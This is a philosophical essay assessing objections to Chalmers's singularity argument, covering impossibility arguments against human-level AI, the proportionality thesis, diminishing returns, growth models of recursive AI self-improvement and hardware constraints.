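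Other critics name something they expect AI to lack. Among the 2012 commentators, Susan Greenfield named understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answers that designers can supply these too, by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* reports a more recent argument by Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they have no bodies. That would rule out one method of building AI, but premise 1 does not depend on any particular method.

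The engineer Igor Aleksander suggested that AI (or at least AI+) is beyond our capacity, because designing a system more intelligent than humans would take complete self-knowledge, which we lack. Chalmers replies that someone could copy a brain by brute force without understanding it and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy.

Arkady Plotnitsky objects that the brain may be too complex to emulate by premise 1's deadline. Chalmers replies with a schedule. By 2100, he expects good simulations of individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He admits these are rough guesses. If they were a thousand years too early, premise 1 would be false, but AI would still arrive.

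### The evolutionary argument

The other argument is shorter:

Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution produced it, people will be able to build AI before long. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The reason for line (ii) is that people have foresight, which evolution lacked. One can object that evolution had extraordinary luck or help from a higher intelligence. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about evolution in both lines. Line (ii) then becomes more plausible, and people who believe evolution had such help or luck have to reject line (i) instead.

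Plotnitsky's worry about complexity also applies to line (ii), where it is harder to answer because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a single brain. Chalmers replies that a process resembling evolution in the relevant respects would be enough, and that it could take a quite different route. He has no proof that such a process would finish within centuries, but he would be surprised if it didn't.

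Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem with line (ii). Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion. Evolution's success here therefore doesn't show that it was easy, and if it was extremely hard, artificial evolution may fail.

Chalmers gives two replies, both of which Shulman and Bostrom had already discussed. One relies on the self-indication assumption, which tells us to favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. In the example, intelligence would arise on a hundred million times as many planets if it were easy to evolve, so the assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that it is easy. The other reply points to octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. We had to find ourselves on a planet with intelligent observers, but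 not necessarily on one with intelligent octopuses, so the octopuses are some evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom's objection weakens one reason for believing premise 1 but gives no reason to think premise 1 is false, so it does not belong on the list of reasons for saying "never". Chalmers can concede much of the objection, because he needs only one sound argument for premise 1.

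### Impossibility by mathematics

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, sorts systems by what they can compute. Systems at level M2 can compute whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. Systems at level M3 can compute more. Bringsjord argues that humans are at M3 while AI is restricted to M2, so AI can never reach human level. This denies premise 1. But his main argument is that no M2 system can create an M3 system, so a sequence starting from ordinary AI will never reach AI++. That argument is an objection to a later step and could succeed even if premise 1 is true.

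Chalmers replies to the main argument that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If humans are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and there may be plenty of room for intelligence above Einstein's. An M2 system might also build an M3 system by manipulating physical processes outside itself. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans are at M3. If they were, noncomputational processes in nature would presumably make us intelligent, and engineers could try to use those processes too.

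Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more elaborate case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the only way to match human intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, meaning among other things that it is chaotic, that a constant supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and that its boundaries and elements change. They say nobody can build such a model of a complex system, so human-level AI is impossible, as strictly as it is impossible for an algorithm to decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the same core argument.

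Landgrebe and Smith disagree with line (ii) of the emulation argument. Their claim that the brain is not a machine sounds like a rejection of line (i), but they also hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and Chalmers hardly requires more than that of a machine. To deny premise 1, they also need the claim that emulation is the only route to human-level AI, since otherwise machine learning or artificial evolution might succeed where emulation fails.

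Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, was less persuaded. He distinguishes between having no known method of modelling complex systems and there being no possible method. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for modelling complex systems. They rely on the failure of existing methods and the pessimism of eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is needed, since people get by with incomplete models of the world and an AI would only have to perform somewhere within the human range.

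The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes a related point. We may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but we can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without being an accurate copy of any particular person. Simon adds that nobody has yet shown that such a machine can be built. But if he and Rapaport are right, Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody can yet model a brain precisely, and premise 1 allows centuries for that.

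In contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition may be a form of computation, and therefore that human-level AI is possible in principle. They argue that it is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data about what people do in different situations and access to any machine learning method, present or future. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing a humanlike behaviour for a situation *s*:

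Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are humanlike, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*) that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

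The proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically with its size. The solver gets examples of inputs and outputs and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and if it didn't, none would. That would solve the intractable puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

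The weak point is the step from human behaviour to the puzzle. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour quickly and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, even though machines learned to classify them years ago.

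This seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. A repaired proof would have to define "humanlike" precisely and account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make some methods good at some kinds of data. It would still cover only attempts to learn from samples of behaviour, whereas someone emulating a brain can also look inside it.

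If the proof worked, it would deny premise 1, because reasonably favourable circumstances don't include astronomical amounts of time and data. But van Rooij and colleagues direct their conclusion mainly at companies that call human-level AI inevitable and imminent, and they speak of what anyone could build "within the next few decades or so". Chalmers could accept that forecast without giving up premise 1.

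### The evidence in late 2026

When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The evidence is now very different, especially in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been an open question since the late 1970s.

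These results bear most directly on Lucas and Penrose, who thought that mathematical insight sets humans apart from machines. The results do not refute them, since a machine can prove many hard theorems and still be unable to prove some sentence that Gödel's theorem rules out for it. But if that limit doesn't stop machines from solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, it is hard to see why it would keep them below the level of the average human. The results also make it much less plausible that human-level AI is more than centuries away. They have no bearing on whether machines understand what they prove, or on whether governments will ban further research.

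One could even argue that human-level AI already exists. Premise 1 requires only the intelligence of an average human, as measured by outputs, and the average human cannot do research mathematics. If this argument is correct, it refutes everyone who says "never", including those who predict that governments will prevent human-level AI, except those who mean that the machines aren't really intelligent.

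An average human can do many things besides mathematics, so whether an AI counts as human-level depends on how much weight each ability gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this precise. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of finitely many tasks and averages the scores, weighted by how much each task matters. If the weights can be chosen freely, the lowest possible average is the system's score on its worst task, because all the weight can go there. Suppose a system scores 0.95 at proving theorems and 0.30 at some practical job, and the pass mark is 0.60. It passes only if theorems carry at least about 46% of the weight. Most people would also fail if a critic chose the weights, since they would score close to 0 on theorems. So a claim that human-level AI does or doesn't exist is incomplete until one says which tasks count and by how much, and Chalmers's definition leaves that open.

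In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks chosen from its own work. It reported that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

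Epoch AI's finding is a good reason to doubt that current models can replace skilled researchers, but a weaker reason to deny that they are AI in Chalmers's sense, because Epoch AI's employees are not average humans. The finding fits van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that rigorous tests will expose the differences between machines and people. But it fits equally well with the view that the models need a few more years, so it gives little support to the claim that human-level AI will never arrive.

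### What a denial of premise 1 leaves standing

Even if one of the critics is right and premise 1 is false, premises 2 and 3 are unaffected, because each begins with "if". Someone who is certain that a friend will never post a letter can still agree that it would arrive within two days if he posted it. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith could accept that AI would soon lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, while insisting that there will never be any AI. Rejecting premise 2 or 3 requires a separate argument.

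Rejecting a premise normally leaves a conclusion unsupported without showing that it is false. But the claim that AI is impossible rules out AI++, because anything that counts as AI++ also counts as AI.

Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that a singularity would require a machine that can build another machine more intelligent than itself. Such a process might conceivably begin with a fairly stupid machine, so they need an extra step to rule this out. They argue that the machine would need people's help, at least early on, and that only a machine with human-level intelligence could persuade them to help.

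Chalmers also says that the process could in principle start below human level, though it is not obvious that any such system exists. This possibility matters most to critics who think AI is possible but too hard for people to design. People might build a weaker system that then improved itself to human level, and if that happened within centuries, premise 1 would still be true.

A Cartesian dualist could dismiss this possibility because a self-improving program would presumably lack the nonphysical ingredient at every stage. Brain implants are harder for the dualist to dismiss. Chalmers stipulates that a brain counts as artificial if its cognitive system has nonbiological parts. A person whose implants made her more intelligent than anyone alive today would therefore be an AI+, and she would still have whatever nonphysical ingredient the rest of us have.

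## Do diminishing returns deny a premise?

Someone who grants that there will be AI+ can still doubt that it would lead to AI++. The usual reason is that each improvement would be smaller, or harder to make, than the last. This looks like an easy case for the capacity test. Suppose every machine in the chain wants to build a successor and has the peace, money and permission to do it. If the gains still shrink to nothing before the chain reaches AI++, some machine lacked the capacity to go further, and premise 3 is false.

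However, people use "diminishing returns" for several different claims, and some are consistent with premise 3. For example, ideas can get harder to find even as machines improve faster and faster.

### The proof of premise 3

Chalmers starts from the first AI+, which he calls AI₁, and its creator, AI₀, which may be a person or a machine. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence by some amount δ, which is easiest to treat as a ratio. One system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it exceeds it by at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and so on up the chain. The proof has three steps and a conclusion:

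(i) If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.

(ii) For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.

(iii) If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

(iv) So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Step (i) is true by definition. Step (iii) holds if AI++ means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, because repeated multiplication by a number greater than 1 eventually passes any multiple.

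That leaves step (ii), which Chalmers derives from two definitions and one substantive claim. By definition, each AIₙ had a less intelligent creator, and systems exercise their capacities when there are no defeaters. The substantive claim is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create. It follows, as in Good's reasoning, that AIₙ can create something significantly more intelligent than itself.

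This claim, the proportionality thesis, is the only contentious part of the proof. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

Chalmers allows a defender to restrict the thesis to one class of systems, one value of δ and a limited number of generations, such as 100. A critic therefore has to argue that growth would stop before that limit, not just that it can't go on for ever.

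At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers what he describes as an analogue, or perhaps a parody, of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people will believe this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to produce a superteacher at all. He also doubts the proportionality thesis for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. AI designers are not limited to one kind of brain, so their case may well be different, but the parody shows that the proportionality thesis needs its own support.

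### Gains that shrink

Chalmers illustrates the danger with a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. After three generations, intelligence is 18% above the start (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 ≈ 1.18), and it never gets more than about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. If every generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would be more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations.

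There are many possibilities between these two. The table takes AI++ to be a hundredfold increase.

| Gains in successive generations | Limit | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | None | 49 |
| 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, … (each gain 2% smaller than the last) | About 130 times the start | 144 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the generation) | None | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
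| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each gain half the last) | 21% above the start | Never |

The gains shrink in every row except the top one, but premise 3 is false regardless of the deadline only in the bottom row. If each gain is 2% smaller than the last, intelligence converges to a limit above AI++. At three months per generation, the machines reach AI++ in 36 years.

If each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, the total gain has no ceiling, so a critic who predicts this series contradicts only the words "soon after". But at one generation per second, reaching AI++ would take more than a hundred times the present age of the universe. An objection to the time clause can therefore give us as much reason as a ceiling would to expect never to see AI++.

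Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which stipulate a minimum step, δ. If δ is 10%, a machine that is only 5% better than its creator does not count as the next AIₙ. Shrinking gains therefore end the chain instead of making it converge.

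This reply makes the proof valid, but it doesn't make the case in the bottom row of the table any less likely. McDermott can restate his point as a denial of step (ii), and Chalmers accepts that one can question that step. The stipulation also makes the proof easier to refute than the premise it supports. If the second gain is 9.8%, step (ii) fails for a δ of 10%, but AI++ may still arrive 142 generations later, so a critic who has refuted the proof still has to show that premise 3 is false.

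McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, for which a small extension is enough. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, so no single method has to be extendible without limit.

His other fallback is speed. Even if machines were close to the limit of intelligence, he says, one of them might achieve in a second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years of the Manhattan Project. He thinks such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Strictly, such speed would not make premise 3 true, because he stipulated that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. But it means the premise could be false with nearly the same consequences.

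### Turing and the average human

In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to many kinds of breakthroughs, and hence to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. Their design capacities seem to differ relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance.

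The first of Thorstad's two complaints is that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that the thesis held then, because the dispute is about whether it would keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement.

The other complaint is that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justification. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers, so the example can hardly show that the two rise together. Chalmers could drop intelligence and run the argument on design ability alone, as his version with the capacity G permits. But then the example works only if Turing's machines had some design ability, which is not obvious, and if the gap between Turing and everyone else was small. Turing's achievements are a reason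 to think it was large.

I doubt the Turing example holds up against this, and Chalmers presents it only as a prima facie case.

Removing the example leaves the thesis with little support, but to show that the thesis is false, a critic needs evidence that returns fall.

### Harder ideas and slower intelligence

Thorstad offers evidence of two kinds, and neither is directly about the size of the gain from one generation to the next.

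The first kind of evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so machines would face it too.

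This seems right, but the Moore's law example also shows that progress need not slow when ideas get harder to find. The doublings continued because companies kept adding labour and capital. Thorstad considers that growth unsustainable, and for human labour it probably is. In an intelligence explosion, however, each improvement would add to the supply of research labour, so the pace of progress would depend on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

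Thorstad's other evidence is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would say happened.

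Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, whatever the starting point. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and nothing about chess makes one of these descriptions the right one.

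Premise 3 does not require intelligence to grow as fast as computing power. If each doubling of intelligence needed a millionfold increase in computing power, the machines might obtain that increase or find better algorithms instead. Whether the computing power would be available is a question about resources.

### Can more researchers make up for harder ideas?

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out a model that makes the contest between labour and difficulty precise. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. Then technology improves at the rate

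d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* lowers the percentage growth rate by about 24%.

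Now let AI systems do all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency with which they use computers. With a fixed stock of computing power *C*, doubling the efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates if and only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4. Both values imply diminishing returns, yet the exponent of *A* is 1.3. Each doubling of *A* makes ideas harder to find but also doubles the workforce, and on balance the growth rate rises by about 23%.

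With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the exponent is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by about 13% each time *A* doubles. *A* grows more slowly than exponentially, roughly as the fifth power of time, but it still passes every finite level.

Suppose *A* starts out growing at 10% a year. A hundredfold increase then takes about 25 years if the exponent is 1.3, 46 years if it is 1, and 76 years if it is 0.8. Even the slowest of these arguably satisfies the time clause, "within decades". If growth starts at 1% a year instead, each figure is ten times as large and none satisfies it. So whether premise 3 is true depends as much on the starting growth rate as on the exponent.

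In this model, diminishing returns can at most contradict the time clause, but this is a result of the equation's form. Ord says in a footnote that standard models of this kind describe diminishing returns in a way that cannot by itself stop growth, and that more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. For example, one can subtract a term that is tiny at first and catches up with the growth term at some high level of *A*. Anyone who uses the simpler equation has therefore assumed that there is no ceiling, though a ceiling is the only outcome that would refute premise 3 outright.

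The model is also about efficiency. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. A hundred times as many researchers of the same ability are not an AI++. He thinks the model is something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

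### A weaker hypothesis and a thousand copies of Ava

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defend the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has better arguments for it, is less vulnerable to the objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for such growth.

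Ord gives an example of why a modest hypothesis can still be worrying. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade, even though progress would not accelerate after the initial jump.

Premise 3 doesn't fully match either side's position in this debate. It requires progress to reach AI++, which is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but allows decades for this. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, noting that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That would be fast enough for Chalmers, so some of Thorstad's case against the hypothesis he attacks doesn't threaten premise 3. But a defender of premise 3 can't retreat to a weaker hypothesis that allows progress to stop well short of AI++.

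In their model, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency. A commenter objected more specifically that doubling a model's thinking time or training does not double the quality of its results, and that a second copy of an AI, unlike a second human researcher, brings no new background or ideas.

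Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. If the laboratory duplicated her, the copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and work on different problems. A laboratory that hires people instead draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new recruit tends to be a little worse than the last. The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would be about as useful as one would expect, but thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots.

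Suppose useful research labour grows as *A*^γ, where the default assumption is γ = 1. The exponent then becomes 1 + γλ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, growth accelerates only if γ is above about 0.57. If γ is 0.5, so that useful labour grows as the square root of *A*, the exponent is 0.95 and growth does not accelerate. The groupthink objection could therefore defeat the prediction of accelerating growth, but within this model it could not produce a ceiling.

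### How long each round takes

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous. Ord objects that each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it matters more than the size of the improvements for the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a finite date.

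Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If it grows in yearly steps, with *A*² added each time, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. Every value is finite, because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that *A* can grow towards infinity at a finite date only if it has no upper bound and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The improvement per step can be tiny. Since he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, he concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

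None of this counts against premise 3, because Chalmers needs something like 49 generations to fit into a few decades, and he doesn't need any quantity to become infinite. Generation time therefore mainly matters for the time clause. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving the main phase of training takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips takes decades. If every generation needed a new kind of lithography machine, AI++ would arrive centuries too late.

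Ord doubts that the shortest loops alone would lead to large gains, because each improves only a small part of the system. Chalmers's argument for "soon after" relies on AI+ running on hardware much faster than brains. Faster hardware would shorten the thinking in each loop, but not necessarily the training runs or factory construction.

Ord guesses that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would speed up as machines took over the research and shortened the loop, settle into a very fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and then level off. On this picture, Premise 3 is true if growth levels off above AI++ and the earlier phases are quick enough.

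He also concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the returns at every level of capability, and faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. Thorstad used much the same point against the Turing example, but it applies equally to a sceptic who finds falling returns over some part of recent history and projects them up to AI++.

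### What the numbers measure

Whether returns diminish also depends on what one measures. Suppose that successive systems get 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% of their tasks right. The gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, which resemble Chalmers's example of a series whose gains shrink toward zero. But the same systems fail on average once in 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, so the number of tasks per failure doubles each time.

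Chalmers anticipates part of the problem. He concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough that we would recognize AI++ as superintelligence.

Ord shows that the answers to some questions don't depend on the scale used. A quantity grows without limit if and only if its logarithm does. So if one person measures the quantity and another measures its logarithm, they may disagree about whether growth is exponential or linear, but they will agree about whether it has a ceiling. This matters because a ceiling below AI++ would refute premise 3 outright. The objection is clearest if the critic avoids percentages and says that no chain of machines will get as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

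Other pairs of measures differ even in whether they have an upper limit. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the average number of tasks between failures can rise forever. Ord warns that the time horizons published by the AI evaluator METR are somewhat like the second measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind tested, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

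### Evidence on the returns to AI research

The economic models at least identify something to measure. *A* accelerates when the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this ratio and describes a study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) as the most detailed attempt so far to estimate it for software. It also warns that good estimates for frontier AI development are hard to obtain.

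The estimates vary with the method. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson quoted some of them, and a commenter who checked the figures found that they did not match the study's main results. For linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best allocation of resources, the paper gave 1.51, while the study's more complex model gives 1.077. Kirk-Giannini said he had meant to use the study's simpler estimates throughout because he trusted them more. He acknowledged two mistakes. For another estimate, he had used the complex model's 1.58 instead of the simple model's 1.66, and he had written the lower end of a 90% confidence interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82.

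The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so it includes both accelerating and decelerating growth. This matters less for Chalmers's argument than it might seem. If λ is 0.7 and efficiency initially grows by 10% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 67 years at the bottom of the interval and 21 years at the top. A larger difficulty is that the estimates describe human researchers working on past problems, so they cannot show whether there is a limit that nobody has yet approached.

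Surveys give some idea of expert opinion, though they are no substitute for such estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% probability to explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Two years is much shorter than the period Chalmers allows, so a researcher could give that answer and still think premise 3 likely.

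Recent measurements show no sign of a slowdown in AI capabilities. Ord notes that METR's time horizons for routine professional tasks done on a computer have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster.

This trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in AI is already running out. It is weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis, because it combines the effects of human research, rapidly growing computing power and whatever the models contribute to their own development. Testing the thesis would require isolating the models' contribution and checking whether better models produce proportionately better successors.

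## Are hardware limits and resource shortages defeaters or denied premises?

Suppose an AI+ has a design for a better successor but cannot get enough chips to train it. The shortage stops the chain of improvement, but it isn't obvious whether the AI+ has a capacity it can't use or lacks the capacity altogether.

Chalmers classes resource shortages as situational defeaters, though he admits that the line is blurry. Limits that physics and computation set on intelligence count against a premise instead.

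Whether a system is "able to create a better system" depends on what resources we assume it has. We say that a pianist in a room without a piano is still able to play, because we imagine adding one piano. For a builder of AI, there is no standard number of chips to add. An AI+ might be able to build a successor 3% better than itself with today's chips, and one 12% better with ten times as many. If an improvement has to be at least 10% to count as a step, this AI+ lacks the capacity with today's chips and has it with the larger supply, even though the AI+ itself hasn't changed.

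Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme illustration. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power available for training, and suppose that a system's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

If *T* is 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms are. If *T* triples, the maximum rises to 900. This limit will look like a ceiling on intelligence to someone who takes *T* as fixed, but like a shortage of computers to someone who expects *T* to grow. The formula is a toy model, but there is evidence for it. Improvements in algorithms have so far helped large training runs much more than small ones.

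### Which resources count?

If we count only the hardware that exists now, Premise 3 might easily be false. But hardly anyone would defend it on that reading, because the premise allows decades for building more hardware.

One could instead count any hardware that physics permits. That would make the premises too easy to satisfy, because sheer size could make up for a lack of ideas. The proportionality thesis would not matter, and every real shortage would be a defeater.

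A better choice is to count the resources that willing people and machines could obtain before the deadline. These include chips that factories could make over the next thirty years, but not a computer the size of a galaxy. The capacity then includes the ability to obtain resources, just as the case of an early war required counting people's ability to learn how to emulate brains. This also fits the capacity test, which assumes motivation and reasonable luck but no miracles.

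### One shortage, three causes

Say the successor needs a million advanced chips and the laboratory can get only a hundred thousand.

A laboratory might be unable to buy the chips it needs to train a successor because a foreign government has banned their export. The ban is a motivational defeater, because the laboratory would buy the chips and train the successor if the government's officials were willing to allow the sale. But the ban may not prevent AI++, because premise 3 doesn't specify which country will build it. If a laboratory in the exporting country does, the ban has only affected who builds it first. A ban that ends after ten years, or that buyers overcome by making their own chips, only delays AI++.

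Suppose nobody forbids a new chip factory, but building one takes five years even when everything goes well. More motivation or better luck would not shorten that wait, so it is not an unfavourable circumstance, and the step still succeeds five years later. One such wait is compatible with premise 3, which allows decades. If each of 49 generations needed its own factory, the chain would take 245 years and the premise would be false as written. If only every fifth generation needed one, the total would be about fifty years, which arguably fits. Extra time spent on permits and lawsuits is different, because it would disappear if everybody were willing.

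Hardware does involve waits of this kind. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a laboratory can use better software for further research almost immediately. This is one reason they focus on explosions driven by software alone.

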